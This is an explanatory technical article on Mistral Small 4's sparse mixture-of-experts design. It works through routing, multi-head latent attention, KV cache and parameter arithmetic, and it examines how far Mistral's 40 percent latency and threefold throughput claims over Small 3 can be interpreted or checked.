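# The sparse mixture-of-experts design of Mistral Small 4 and its speed claims

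## What Mistral Small 4 is and how a mixture-of-experts model works

Mistral Small 4 is a large language model that the French company Mistral AI released on 16 March 2026. It takes text and images and writes text. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone download it, change it and use it commercially. The model has 119 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only about 6 billion of them to compute each token (a word or part of a word). It can do this because it is a mixture of experts (MoE). Each layer contains 128 small networks, called experts, and each token passes through four of them. Mistral says that the model finishes a request in 40 percent less time than its predecessor, Mistral Small 3, or, in a different setup, serves three times as many requests per second.

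Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) gives a context window of 256k tokens, which is the most text the model can take into account at once. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026) gives the exact limit as 262,144 tokens. Users can switch reasoning on or off with each request. With `reasoning_effort="none"` the model answers straight away, and with `"high"` it first writes out its working step by step. These steps add tokens, so a reasoning answer takes longer even though the model writes each token at the same speed.

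Mistral presents the model as a merger of three earlier lines, but its lists of the three differ. The announcement first lists Magistral (reasoning), Pixtral (images) and Devstral (coding agents), then later replaces Pixtral with the ordinary Mistral Small chat model. The model card, Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, gives the second list, which also fits the history better because the Small line could already read images. Mistral also gives different counts of active parameters, those used to compute each token. The announcement gives 6 billion, or 8 billion with the embedding and output layers, while the model card gives 6.5 billion without a breakdown.

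Mistral Small 3 came out on 30 January 2025 with 24 billion parameters, a fifth as many as Small 4. It is a dense model, so every token uses all the parameters, as OSS Report's *Mistral Small 24B Instruct 2501* notes. Mistral designed it for quick responses. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3* (2025) attributes its speed to having far fewer layers than competing models, and gives a figure of 150 tokens per second. Version 3.1, released in March 2025, added image input and raised the context window from 32k to 128k tokens. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3.1* (2025) repeats the figure of 150 tokens per second. Version 3.2, released in June 2025, was a minor update that improved instruction following and made answers less repetitive, according to the model description on Ollama, a service for running models locally. It kept the same architecture, as VentureBeat's *Mistral just updated its open source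 Small model from 3.1 to 3.2* reported. The three versions therefore probably run at about the same speed, at least on short text prompts. Mistral deprecated 3.2 on 30 April 2026 and directs its users to Small 4, which was still active in late November 2026 according to ChangeRadar's tracking page *Mistral*.

### Tokens, layers and the feed-forward block

Software cuts the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of transformer layers, each of which adjusts them. An output layer then turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from those scores.

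A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention comes first, and brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. The feed-forward block then transforms each vector on its own, without looking at its neighbours. In its simplest form, which *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) sets beside the MoE version, the block computes

$$FFN(x) = W_2 \cdot ReLU(W_1 \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are large tables of parameters. The block multiplies the vector by the first table, sets any negative values to zero (the ReLU step), and multiplies the result by the second table.

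An MoE layer keeps attention unchanged but replaces the single feed-forward block with many, called experts. It also adds a router, a small learned function that selects which experts process each token.

### One token in a layer with eight experts

Mistral's earlier model Mixtral 8x7B has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token, which makes it a convenient size for an example. The rule, as Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, give it, is

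$$y = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} G(x)_i \cdot E_i(x), \qquad G(x) = \text{Softmax}(\text{TopK}(x \cdot W_g))$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, $G(x)_i$ is the weight on that output, and $W_g$ holds the router's own parameters.

Suppose a token's vector arrives at the router. Multiplying it by $W_g$ gives eight scores, one per expert (the numbers here are invented):

| Expert | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
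|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 1.9 | −0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | −1.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

TopK keeps the two highest scores, those of experts 1 and 4, and discards the other six. Softmax turns the two remaining scores into positive weights that add up to one. Since $e^{1.9}$ is about 6.69 and $e^{1.1}$ is about 3.00, expert 1 gets a weight of 0.69 and expert 4 gets 0.31. Both experts then process the vector. If the first number in expert 1's output is 3.0 and the first number in expert 4's is −1.0, the first number in the layer's output is 0.69 × 3.0 − 0.31 × 1.0 = 1.76. The layer computes the remaining numbers the same way. All of the saving comes from not running the other six experts for this token.

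The next layer has its own router and eight experts, so the token is routed again there. In Mistral Small 4, the router picks 4 of 128 experts, and each layer also has one shared expert that processes every token, according to *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models on servers. Choosing 4 experts from 128 allows about 10.7 million combinations, compared with 28 possible pairs in a Mixtral layer.

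Jiang and colleagues looked for experts in Mixtral that specialised in particular subjects, such as biology or law, and found none. The router spread tokens over the experts in nearly the same proportions for mathematics-heavy preprints, medical abstracts and philosophy papers. The patterns they did see were closer to syntax. For instance, the router kept sending indentation in computer code to the same experts. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share experts. In a middle layer, the router's first choice was the same for two consecutive tokens about 24 to 28 percent of the time, depending on the kind of text, compared with 12.5 percent by chance.

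### Why memory and computation come apart

The router selects experts for a token only when that token reaches it, and the next token may need different ones. A server therefore normally keeps all the experts in memory, including those the current token doesn't use. This means the memory requirement depends on the model's total parameters, even though the amount of arithmetic per token depends on its active parameters.

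Mixtral's total and active parameter counts can be calculated from its published dimensions. Its vectors have 4,096 numbers, and its experts are slightly more elaborate than the block described above. Each consists of three tables of 4,096 by 14,336 parameters, or about 176 million parameters in all. Eight experts in each of 32 layers come to 45.1 billion. Attention, the routers, and the input and output tables add only 1.6 billion, for a total of 46.7 billion. A single token uses two experts per layer, or 11.3 billion parameters across the 32 layers. Adding the same 1.6 billion gives about 12.9 billion active parameters. These results match the 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters that Jiang and colleagues state.

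A designer can therefore add experts without changing how many are chosen per token, which makes the model larger but adds almost no arithmetic per token. Mistral Small 4 goes much further in this direction than Mixtral did. Compared with Mistral Small 3, it needs about five times the memory for its weights in the same number format, but roughly a quarter of the parameter arithmetic per token.

That ratio does not directly determine speed. Jiang and colleagues caution that a count of active parameters ignores how much memory the model needs and how efficiently it uses the hardware, and that routing adds overhead. The count also leaves out the part of the attention work that grows with the length of the text.

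### How many bytes a weight takes

The memory a model needs also depends on how precisely the computer stores each parameter, or weight. BF16, a common format for language models, uses two bytes per parameter, and FP8 uses one.

NVFP4, a format from the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses only four bits per weight, which can represent just fifteen different values between −6 and 6. These values alone would be far too coarse, so NVFP4 divides the weights into groups of 16 and stores a scale factor with each group (NVIDIA, *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference*). Multiplying a four-bit value by its group's scale factor gives approximately the original weight. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, compare the scheme to a ruler with very few marks that one can reposition for each group. The scale factor takes eight bits, so 16 weights need 16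 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits each, which is a little over half a byte.

Multiplying these sizes by the parameter counts gives the memory for the weights alone:

| Format | Bytes per weight | Mistral Small 3 (24 billion) | Mistral Small 4 (119 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2 | 48 GB | 238 GB |
| FP8 | 1 | 24 GB | 119 GB |
| NVFP4 | about 0.56 | 13.5 GB | 67 GB |

Actual memory use is somewhat higher because a running model needs working space beyond its weights. For example, the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces a model card that lists Mistral Small 3.2 as needing about 55 GB of GPU memory in BF16. Models also mix formats. Mistral distributes Small 4 mainly in FP8, but vLLM's guide lists the image-processing parts and the output layer as BF16. Mistral also made a separate NVFP4 version, *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603-NVFP4*, with the vLLM and Red Hat teams.

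Storing weights in fewer bits can reduce a model's accuracy somewhat. NVIDIA found a loss of 1 percent or less on key language tasks when it converted another large MoE model, DeepSeek-R1, from FP8 to NVFP4. But the format reduces the number of bytes a chip has to fetch, and fetching them limits speed for much of the time a model is answering.

### Prefill, decode and batches

A model generates an answer in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces the rest one at a time, because each token depends on the one before.

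Attention needs intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token. The server stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) explains that each decode step then has to compute new entries only for the latest token. The cache uses more memory as the text gets longer and as the number of requests in progress increases.

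Prefill and decode are usually limited by different parts of the hardware. Prefill uses each weight fetched from memory to process many tokens, so the chip's arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it runs. In decode, a server with a single request has to fetch all the active weights and the KV cache to produce one token, which leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle. Decode is therefore typically limited by memory speed, according to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026).

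Servers get around this by batching, or processing tokens from several requests in the same step. In a dense model, one pass over the weights can then serve 32 requests almost as easily as one. *TD-Pipe* (2025) points out that prefill needs only a very small batch to keep the chip busy, while decode needs a much larger one. The gain from batching is less straightforward with an MoE model, because the router may send different tokens in the batch to different experts, and the server has to fetch every expert that at least one token needs.

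### Latency and throughput

Latency is how long one user waits. It consists of the time to first token, which covers prefill and any queueing, and the time to generate the rest of the answer. NVIDIA calls the sum end-to-end latency, and Mistral calls it end-to-end completion time in its 40 percent claim. Throughput, the subject of Mistral's threefold claim, is the number of requests or tokens a server finishes per second across all its users.

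Batching can make one better and the other worse. Take a server that writes answers of 200 tokens, leave prefill aside, and suppose that a decode step takes 10 milliseconds with one request in the batch and 20 milliseconds with 32:

| Requests in the batch | Time per step | Time for one answer | Requests per second | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 2 s | 0.5 | 100 |
| 32 | 20 ms | 4 s | 8 | 1,600 |

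Each user in the larger batch waits twice as long, but the server completes sixteen times as many requests. Prefill has a similar trade-off. Grouping more new prompts together raises throughput but delays the first token, according to *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026), and a server that prioritises answers already in progress makes new requests wait.

The two measures can differ greatly. In a benchmark run that NVIDIA published, a server produced 11,077 tokens per second in total but only about 117 per user. It completed 86.5 requests per second with an average latency of 1.09 seconds, which implies that about 95 requests were in progress at any moment. Either token figure could fairly be reported as the server's speed. Measuring tools also differ in what they count, and NVIDIA's *Metrics* advises comparing results only where the definitions match.

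## Mistral's own speed claims

Mistral AI gives the two claims as separate bullet points in its launch announcement, each with its own setup in brackets. One promises a "40% reduction in end-to-end completion time (latency-optimized setup)". The other promises "3x more requests per second (throughput-optimized setup) compared to Mistral Small 3". Only the throughput bullet names the older model. However, Mistral AI's model card joins both claims in one sentence that ends with "compared to Mistral Small 3", so Small 3 is almost certainly the baseline for both. ("3x more" could literally mean four times as many, but the usual reading is three times as many.)

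### Two results from two setups

A latency-optimized setup usually processes few requests at once, while a throughput-optimized one fills the batch, which makes requests wait longer. A user therefore shouldn't expect both of Mistral's gains at once, and multiplying them into a fivefold improvement makes no sense.

The threefold claim doesn't even settle whether an individual user waits less. On a steadily loaded server, the number of requests in progress equals the requests completed per second times the average time each one takes. Suppose a Small 3 server has 32 requests in progress and completes 8 per second, so that each takes 4 seconds. A Small 4 server that completes 24 per second would satisfy the claim in every one of these cases:

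| Server | Requests in progress | Requests per second | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 3 | 32 | 8 | 4 s |
| Small 4 | 32 | 24 | 1.3 s |
| Small 4 | 96 | 24 | 4 s |
| Small 4 | 192 | 24 | 8 s |

In the last row, each user waits twice as long as before, even though the server does three times as much work. Mistral's announcement doesn't give a completion time for the throughput result or a throughput for the latency result.

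The trade-off can be mild. In an article on serving Mistral's earlier MoE model, NVIDIA says there is often a range in which a small increase in response time yields a large increase in throughput. A setting in that range might deliver a good part of both gains, but the announcement includes no figures for such a setting.

### Converting the 40 percent

If a request took 10 seconds with Small 3, a 40 percent reduction brings it down to 6 seconds. The speedup is the old time divided by the new time:

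$$\frac{T_{old}}{T_{new}} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.4} \approx 1.67$$

So Small 4 would finish five requests, one after another, in the time Small 3 needs for three.

Mistral and the press often used looser wording. TestingCatalog, an AI product news site, quotes a launch-day post in which Mistral's developer account shortened the claims to "40% faster, 3x more throughput". The Decoder's *Mistral's new Small 4 model punches above its weight* also uses "40 percent faster". Taken literally, 40 percent faster means 1.4 times the speed, which would cut a 10-second request to 7.1 seconds. That is a reduction of 29 percent, which is less than Mistral claimed.

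TestingCatalog's summary is "40% lower latency". That is correct if latency means the time for the whole request, but people also use the word for the time to first token or the gap between tokens. Mistral has also used it for a rate, citing "150 tokens/s latency" in its launch post for Small 3. A reader who takes latency to mean the time to first token would expect answers to start 40 percent sooner, which Mistral hasn't claimed.

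"Throughput" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to requests or tokens. Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, notes that a system handling short requests completes more of them per second than one handling long requests, even if both produce the same number of tokens. Mistral specifies requests in its full wording.

As a formula, the completion time is

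$$T = TTFT + (N - 1) \cdot t$$

where $TTFT$ is the time to first token, $N$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $t$ is the average time for each token after the first. A 40 percent reduction in $T$ could come from faster prefill, faster decode or a shorter answer. The design of the model affects the first two directly, but the length of the answer also depends on how Mistral trained the model and on the test's settings.

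### Which test conditions Mistral has published

To repeat the tests, an outsider would need to know what Mistral ran and how. Gaikwad's *Benchmarking Methodology for Large Language Model Serving* (2026) is a convenient checklist, although it is one independent researcher's draft and not an agreed standard. Gaikwad asks testers to report the model's version and number format, the type and number of GPUs, the prompt and answer lengths, and the load on the server. They should also report whether the server reuses stored results for repeated prompt openings, and whether they timed the model alone or a complete online service. A test of Small 4 should add whether reasoning and speculative decoding were on. (In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single step.)

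*Mistral Small 4*, a guide from the makers of SGLang, another program for running models on servers, briefly describes two speed tests. The latency test sends 10 requests, one at a time, and the throughput test sends 1,000 requests, with up to 100 in progress. Both set the prompt length to 1,024 tokens and the answer length to 512. Anyone could run the same commands on Small 3 and compare the results. As of May 2026, the guide had no results for either test and repeated Mistral's two claims in its introduction.

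Mistral's announcement, model cards and documentation page, Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* (2026), contain much less:

| Condition | What Mistral's public pages give |
|---|---|
| Version of Small 3 | No version number |
| GPUs | Recommended hardware, without a link to the speed tests |
| Number format | The same claims for the FP8 and NVFP4 versions |
| Prompt and answer lengths | Nothing |
| Batch | Only the labels "latency-optimized" and "throughput-optimized" |
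| Serving software | A recommendation to use vLLM |
| Speculative decoding | An optional add-on, with no word on whether the tests used it |

The developer account's post adds nothing to this, but the announcement refers customers to technical documentation on Mistral's AI Governance Hub, which may include the details. The hub has sections for individual models. AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B*, part of a project that grades developers' summaries of their training data, refers to one such summary in the hub's section on another Mistral model. That reference doesn't show whether the hub also covers the speed tests.

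Mistral doesn't specify which version of Small 3 it used. The version probably has little effect on the time per token, but it could affect completion time if Mistral let each model generate until it stopped on its own, because 3.2 is less prone to repetition.

The speed comparison could depend heavily on how many GPUs each model used. NVIDIA's copy of Mistral AI's model card lists H100 and H200 GPUs as test hardware, with the model on one, two or four of them, but nothing links any of these setups to the speed claims. In vLLM's guide, Small 4 runs on two GPUs, whereas Small 3 needs only about 55 GB in BF16, according to OSS Report, and so fits on one large GPU. If Mistral had compared Small 4 on two GPUs with Small 3 on one, three times the requests per second would be only 1.5 times as many per GPU. When Mistral launched Small 3, it described the model as more than three times faster than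 Llama 3.3 70B "on the same hardware". The Small 4 claims lack that phrase, so it is unclear whether the hardware was the same.

There is better evidence on the number format and speculative decoding. Right after the two claims, the model card offers the NVFP4 version and the drafting model as ways "to further improve efficiency". This suggests that Mistral measured the FP8 version without speculative decoding, and that both options would add to the stated gains. The other cards make this inference less certain. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B NVFP4* and Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B Eagle*, the card for the drafting model, repeat the same sentence with the same figures, even though these downloads should change the speed. On the page that collects them, Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4*, the company recommends FP8 for the best accuracy and the other two for higher throughput.

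### The same gain without any experts

A dense model could show a 40 percent improvement over itself if the test conditions changed. Suppose that Small 3 in BF16 takes 0.5 seconds to produce the first token, then writes an answer of 200 tokens at 10 milliseconds each (these numbers are invented, and the table ignores the small correction for the first token):

| Test of Small 3 | Time to first token | Tokens in the answer | Time per token | Completion time |
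|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.5 s | 200 | 10 ms | 2.5 s |
| FP8 | 0.5 s | 200 | 5 ms | 1.5 s |
| BF16, shorter answer | 0.5 s | 100 | 10 ms | 1.5 s |

Two changes that don't depend on a mixture-of-experts design can cut completion time by 40 percent. If fetching the weights limits decode speed, switching to FP8 achieves this cut by roughly halving the time per token. Halving the length of the answer reduces completion time by the same amount, although the model generates tokens no faster.

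A tester could easily compare the two models in different formats by mistake, because the 55 GB figure for Small 3 assumes BF16, while Small 4's main version comes in FP8. Part of the speed gain would then come from the smaller weights, but the tester might credit all of it to the mixture of experts.

Answer length can distort the throughput figure in the same way. A server that writes 1,600 tokens per second completes 8 answers per second if each is 200 tokens long, or about 24 if each is 67 tokens long. The shorter answers triple the requests per second, though the server writes tokens no faster.

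Nothing suggests that Mistral did any of this, and testers ordinarily keep the format and answer length the same. There is also some evidence that shorter answers don't explain the gain. Mistral describes Small 4 with reasoning off as equivalent in chat style to Small 3.2, so its ordinary answers are probably about as long. Unequal conditions could also have worked against Small 4, for example if Mistral had tested Small 3 in a more compact format. Without knowing the test conditions, nobody outside Mistral can work out how much of the 40 percent comes from the sparse design, but they can calculate whether the design could produce such gains.

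### The claim about shorter answers

Mistral also claims that Small 4 needs less output than some competing models to achieve similar or better scores. On AA LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, Small 4 with reasoning scores 0.72 with an average output of 1,600 characters. Mistral reports that Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, need 5,800 to 6,100 characters for comparable performance. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it reports that Small 4 outperforms OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B with 20 percent less output. VentureBeat gives the lengths from Mistral's chart as 18,700 characters for Small 4 and 23,600 for GPT-OSS, which makes Small 4's output 21 percent shorter.

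Shorter answers reduce $N$ in the formula above and leave $t$ unchanged. At roughly four characters per token, 1,600 characters are about 400 tokens and 6,000 characters are about 1,500. If both models generated 100 tokens per second, Small 4 would finish its answer in 4 seconds and the Qwen model in 15. The percentage difference in total waiting time would be smaller, because both models first have to process the long documents. If that took 10 seconds for each, the totals would be 14 and 25 seconds, so the wait for Small 4 would be 44 percent shorter, compared with a 73 percent reduction in text.

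Mistral's character counts don't show which model finishes first, because a faster model can make up for longer answers. Leaving prefill aside, a Qwen model would have to write about 3.6 to 3.8 times as fast as Small 4 to finish the AA LCR answers in the same time. GPT-OSS would need to be only 1.26 times as fast to do so on LiveCodeBench. Mistral uses "efficiency per token" in this part of the announcement to mean how well a model scores for the amount of text it produces. That is useful to buyers, who pay for each output token, but it doesn't measure computing speed.

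Brevity also has to be weighed against accuracy, and VentureBeat notes that Qwen 3.5 122B and Qwen 3-next 80B outperform Small 4 on LiveCodeBench. Mistral makes these comparisons with other companies' models, so they don't support the claim that Small 4 is faster than Small 3.

On LiveCodeBench, Small 4 writes an average of 2,100 characters per problem with reasoning off and 18,700 with reasoning on, about nine times as many. Suppose that Small 3's answers are as long as Small 4's without reasoning, that Small 4 needs 40 percent less time per token, and that prefill time is negligible. Then a user who switches from Small 3 to Small 4 and turns reasoning on would wait about 8.9 × 0.6 = 5.3 times as long for each answer.

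## What the published model files show about the architecture

The Mistral Small 4 download includes the model's weights and a configuration file that lists its dimensions, such as the number of layers, the length of the vectors and the size of the experts. With these dimensions, a reader can follow a token through a layer and count the parameters without relying on Mistral's rounded figures.

NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.mistral4.configuration*, a documentation page for a training library, lists a full set of architecture dimensions. These are only defaults, which the library replaces with the values in a model's own configuration file, so they need checking. A model page from the cloud company Vultr gives the same number of layers, vector length and number of attention heads. vLLM's *mistralai/Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603* reports that the released configuration allows for a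 million token positions, as NVIDIA's default does. Calculations from NVIDIA's values also give exactly the active parameter count and KV cache size listed in Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a reference collection of model designs. Dell's copy of Mistral AI's model card lists a total of 119.4 billion parameters, which is more precise than the usual 119 billion.

| Dimension | NVIDIA's default | What supports it |
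|---|---|---|
| Layers | 36 | Vultr, Raschka |
| Numbers in a token's vector (width) | 4,096 | Vultr |
| Attention heads | 32 | Vultr |
| Routed experts per layer, and how many a token uses | 128 and 4 | Mistral AI |
| Shared experts per layer | 1 | vLLM, Raschka |
| Inner width of an expert | 2,048 | The total parameter count |
| Cached numbers per token and layer | 320 | Raschka's cache size |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 131,072 | Raschka's active count |
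| Groups of experts, and how many a token may use | 8 and 1 | Nothing |

The grouping in the last row changes how the router selects experts but adds no parameters, so the counts can't confirm it.

### Attention in a layer

In the layer, a token's vector of 4,096 numbers first goes through attention. Attention has 32 heads, which run in parallel with different parameters. In ordinary attention, a head computes three shorter vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the head scores each earlier token by multiplying the new token's query and the earlier token's key number by number and adding up the products. Softmax turns these scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. The server stores the keys and values in the KV cache.

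Small 4 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores a short summary of each token instead. For a token at position $t$ with vector $h_t$, the layer computes

$$c_t = W_c h_t, \qquad r_t = R_t(W_r h_t)$$

The summary $c_t$ has 256 numbers and $r_t$ has 64. $R_t$ rotates pairs of numbers by angles that depend on the token's position, so that a score can reflect how far apart two tokens are. The cache holds only these 320 numbers. Head $i$ can recover its key and value from them:

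$$k_{t,i} = [K_i c_t \,;\, r_t], \qquad v_{t,i} = V_i c_t$$

$K_i$ and $V_i$ are head $i$'s own tables of parameters. $K_i$ produces 64 numbers, which together with $r_t$ make a key of 128 numbers, and $V_i$ produces a value of 128 numbers. All 32 heads share the same $c_t$ and $r_t$.

It would be slow to rebuild every earlier token's key at each decode step, but the algebra offers a way around this. If $q$ is the half of the head's query that goes with $c_t$, that part of the score is

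$$q \cdot (K_i c_t) = (K_i^T q) \cdot c_t$$

The server can therefore multiply the new query by $K_i^T$ once and compare the result with each stored summary. With 10,000 earlier tokens, this replaces 10,000 multiplications by a table with one. For the values, the head can likewise add up the weighted summaries and then multiply the total by $V_i$. The rotation differs for every token, so applying it to the recovered keys would prevent this shortcut. The design therefore keeps position information in 64 separate numbers.

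The cache stays small only if the software running the model stores the summaries rather than the keys and values rebuilt from them. Mistral AI's recommended command for running the model selects an attention program for MLA in vLLM.

The layer also compresses queries from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 before expanding them for the heads. This halves the parameters that produce the queries but doesn't affect the cache, because the server doesn't store queries. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.mistral4.model* describes the mechanism as the MLA of DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese MoE model, with one addition. Small 4 scales the position part of each query by a factor that depends on the token's position in the text, which is meant to help with long texts. For long contexts, the model also uses YaRN, which stretches the position encoding. According to vLLM, YaRN extends a base of about 8,000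 tokens by a factor of 128, which gives the million positions in the configuration, although Mistral recommends using only 256k.

### The KV cache per token

For each token, Small 4 caches 320 numbers in each of its 36 layers, or 11,520 numbers in total. In BF16, which uses two bytes per number, they take 23,040 bytes, or about 23 KB. Raschka lists 22.5 KiB, which is the same amount in units of 1,024 bytes.

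Mistral Small 3 has a different form of attention, in which several heads share keys and values. Its dimensions appear in a configuration file on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The file belongs to a fine-tuned copy and names Mistral's Small 3 base model as its source. It lists 40 layers with 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads of size 128. The dimensions in the file add up to 23.6 billion parameters, which fits Mistral's figure of 24 billion. Each layer stores a key and a value for each of the 8 heads:

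| Model | Cached numbers per layer | Layers | Cache per token in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 3 | 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 | 40 | 164 KB |
| Small 4 | 256 + 64 = 320 | 36 | 23 KB |
| Small 4 if it stored full keys and values | 2 × 32 × 128 = 8,192 | 36 | 590 KB |

Small 4's cache is about one-seventh the size of Small 3's. Nearly all of the reduction comes from MLA, and a little from having four fewer layers. At 32,768 tokens, the cache takes 0.75 GB instead of 5.4 GB, so a server can handle more or longer requests at once with the same memory.

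The smaller cache does not come from the mixture of experts. MiniMax M2.7, for example, is an MoE model with 10 billion active parameters, but it shares keys and values the way Small 3 does, and Raschka lists its cache at 248 KiB per token, eleven times Small 4's. Between Small 3 and Small 4, Mistral both added the mixture of experts and changed how the model handles keys and values, so any speed difference between the two can't all be attributed to the experts.

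Small 4 compresses heavily even for an MLA model. Raschka lists Kimi K2.5, a much larger MLA model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 68.6 KiB over 61 layers, which works out to 576 numbers per layer. A shorter summary saves memory but can hold less information about each token. The dimensions alone don't show whether this makes Small 4 less accurate on long texts.

### The router

The layer adds the attention output to the token's vector, and the result goes to the router and the experts. NanoCode012 (2026), in *feat*, a code change that added Small 4 to the training program Axolotl, sets out the router's steps. Write $x$ for the vector and $W_g$ for the router's table of 4,096 by 128 parameters. The router computes a probability for each of the 128 experts, selects a set $S$ of four, and rescales their probabilities:

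$$p = \text{Softmax}(W_g^T x), \qquad g_i = s \cdot \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} \quad \text{for } i \in S$$

The scaling factor $s$ is 1 in NVIDIA's defaults, so the four weights add up to one.

This rule gives the same weights as the one in Mixtral, Mistral's first MoE model, although Mixtral discards the low scores before applying softmax. Here, softmax divides $e^{z_i}$, where $z_i$ is the raw score of expert $i$, by the sum over all 128 experts. That sum appears in both the numerator and the denominator of $g_i$, so it cancels out.

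Grouping could make a real difference. With NVIDIA's defaults, the 128 experts form 8 groups of 16, and a token may use experts from only one group. In NanoCode012's code, the router adds up the two highest probabilities in each group and keeps the group with the largest sum. Here is an invented example:

| Group | Two highest probabilities | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 and 0.05 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.15 and 0.12 | 0.27 |
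| The other six | Lower | At most 0.10 |

The router keeps group B and takes all four experts from it, even though the token's highest-scoring expert is in group A. Without groups, the router would take that expert first.

Grouping would also cut the number of possible combinations of four experts from about 10.7 million to 8 × 1,820 = 14,560. Designers usually accept this restriction to reduce communication between GPUs. If each group sits on its own GPU, a token goes to only one GPU for its routed experts.

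It is unclear whether the released model works this way. The only evidence is NVIDIA's defaults, which are weak evidence because a model's own file overrides them. NanoCode012's code supports either arrangement and skips the group step if the configuration specifies a single group. The setting does not affect how many parameters a token uses, so the counts below hold in both cases.

### The experts and the weighted sum

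Each expert is a small feed-forward network with three tables of parameters:

$$E(x) = W_{down}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{gate}\,x) \odot (W_{up}\,x)\big)$$

$W_{gate}$ and $W_{up}$ each turn the 4,096 numbers into 2,048. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that pushes strongly negative numbers towards zero. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two sets of 2,048 numbers pairwise, so one set controls how much of the other gets through. $W_{down}$ then turns the 2,048 products back into 4,096 numbers. The three tables are the same size, so an expert has 3 × 4,096 × 2,048 = 25.2 million parameters.

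Mistral AI calls this a "granular" mixture of experts. Small 4 has many more experts than Mixtral 8x7B, and each does much less computation. A Mixtral expert takes vectors of the same width, but its inner width is 14,336, which makes it exactly seven times as large.

The layer combines five outputs, although Mistral's description of "128 experts, with 4 active per token" suggests four:

$$y = E_{shared}(x) + \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

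The extra term comes from the shared expert, which is the same size as a routed expert but bypasses the router, so its output is added at full weight. The usual argument for a shared expert is that it can learn what nearly all tokens need, so the routed experts don't each have to learn it. When the model is served, the shared expert behaves like a small dense block, since every token in a batch uses its weights.

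Finally, the layer adds $y$ to the token's vector and passes the result to the next layer. All 36 layers follow this pattern. Some MoE models begin with a few dense layers, and NVIDIA's class has a setting for how many, which defaults to zero. The total parameter count supports a value of zero, because each layer's routed experts hold 3.2 billion parameters, and replacing one layer's experts with a dense block would leave the total about 3 billion short.

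These dimensions don't show what the experts specialise in. To find out, someone would have to run different kinds of text through the model and record the router's choices, as Jiang and colleagues did for Mixtral. The open weights make such a study possible. The same recordings would show how evenly the router spreads tokens over the experts, which affects how many experts a server has to fetch for a batch. The weights don't contain a record of the training data.

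### Where the 119 billion parameters are

The attention tables in each layer have 28.0 million parameters in total, only slightly more than one expert. The tables for queries have 8.4 million, those that compress and expand keys and values have 2.9 million, and the one that combines the outputs of the heads has 16.8 million.

The model also needs an embedding table, which holds a vector for each of the 131,072 possible tokens, and an output table of the same size. Some models use one table for both, but NVIDIA's defaults specify two.

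| Part | Calculation | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 36 × 128 × 25.2 million | 115.96 |
| Shared experts | 36 × 25.2 million | 0.91 |
| Attention | 36 × 28.0 million | 1.01 |
| Routers | 36 × 4,096 × 128 | 0.02 |
| Embedding table | 131,072 × 4,096 | 0.54 |
| Output layer | 131,072 × 4,096 | 0.54 |
| Language model in total | | 118.97 |

Dell's page lists 119.4 billion parameters, which leaves about 0.43 billion for the parts that handle images. NVIDIA lists these parts as an image encoder in the style of Pixtral, Mistral's earlier vision model, and a projector that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. The close match with Dell's figure is good evidence that 2,048 is the right inner width for the experts. With a width of 1,536, for example, the routed experts would hold only 87 billion parameters.

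About 97 percent of the model's parameters are in the routed experts, and each token uses one in 32 of those.

### Three figures for the active parameters

Only four routed experts per layer count towards the active parameters, but everything else in the layers does:

| Part | Active parameters (billions) |
|---|---|
| Four routed experts per layer | 3.62 |
| Shared experts | 0.91 |
| Attention and routers | 1.03 |
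| **All layers** | **5.56** |
| With the output layer | 6.10 |
| With the output layer and embedding table | 6.63 |

The last figure matches Raschka's exactly. For estimating speed, 6.10 billion is more useful, because the server multiplies the token's vector by the whole output table but only looks up one row of 4,096 numbers in the embedding table. The same count for Small 3 is 22.9 billion, 3.8 times as many.

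An estimate based only on the "4 active experts" leaves out the shared expert, so it gives 4.65 billion active parameters for the layers instead of 5.56 billion, which is about a sixth too low.

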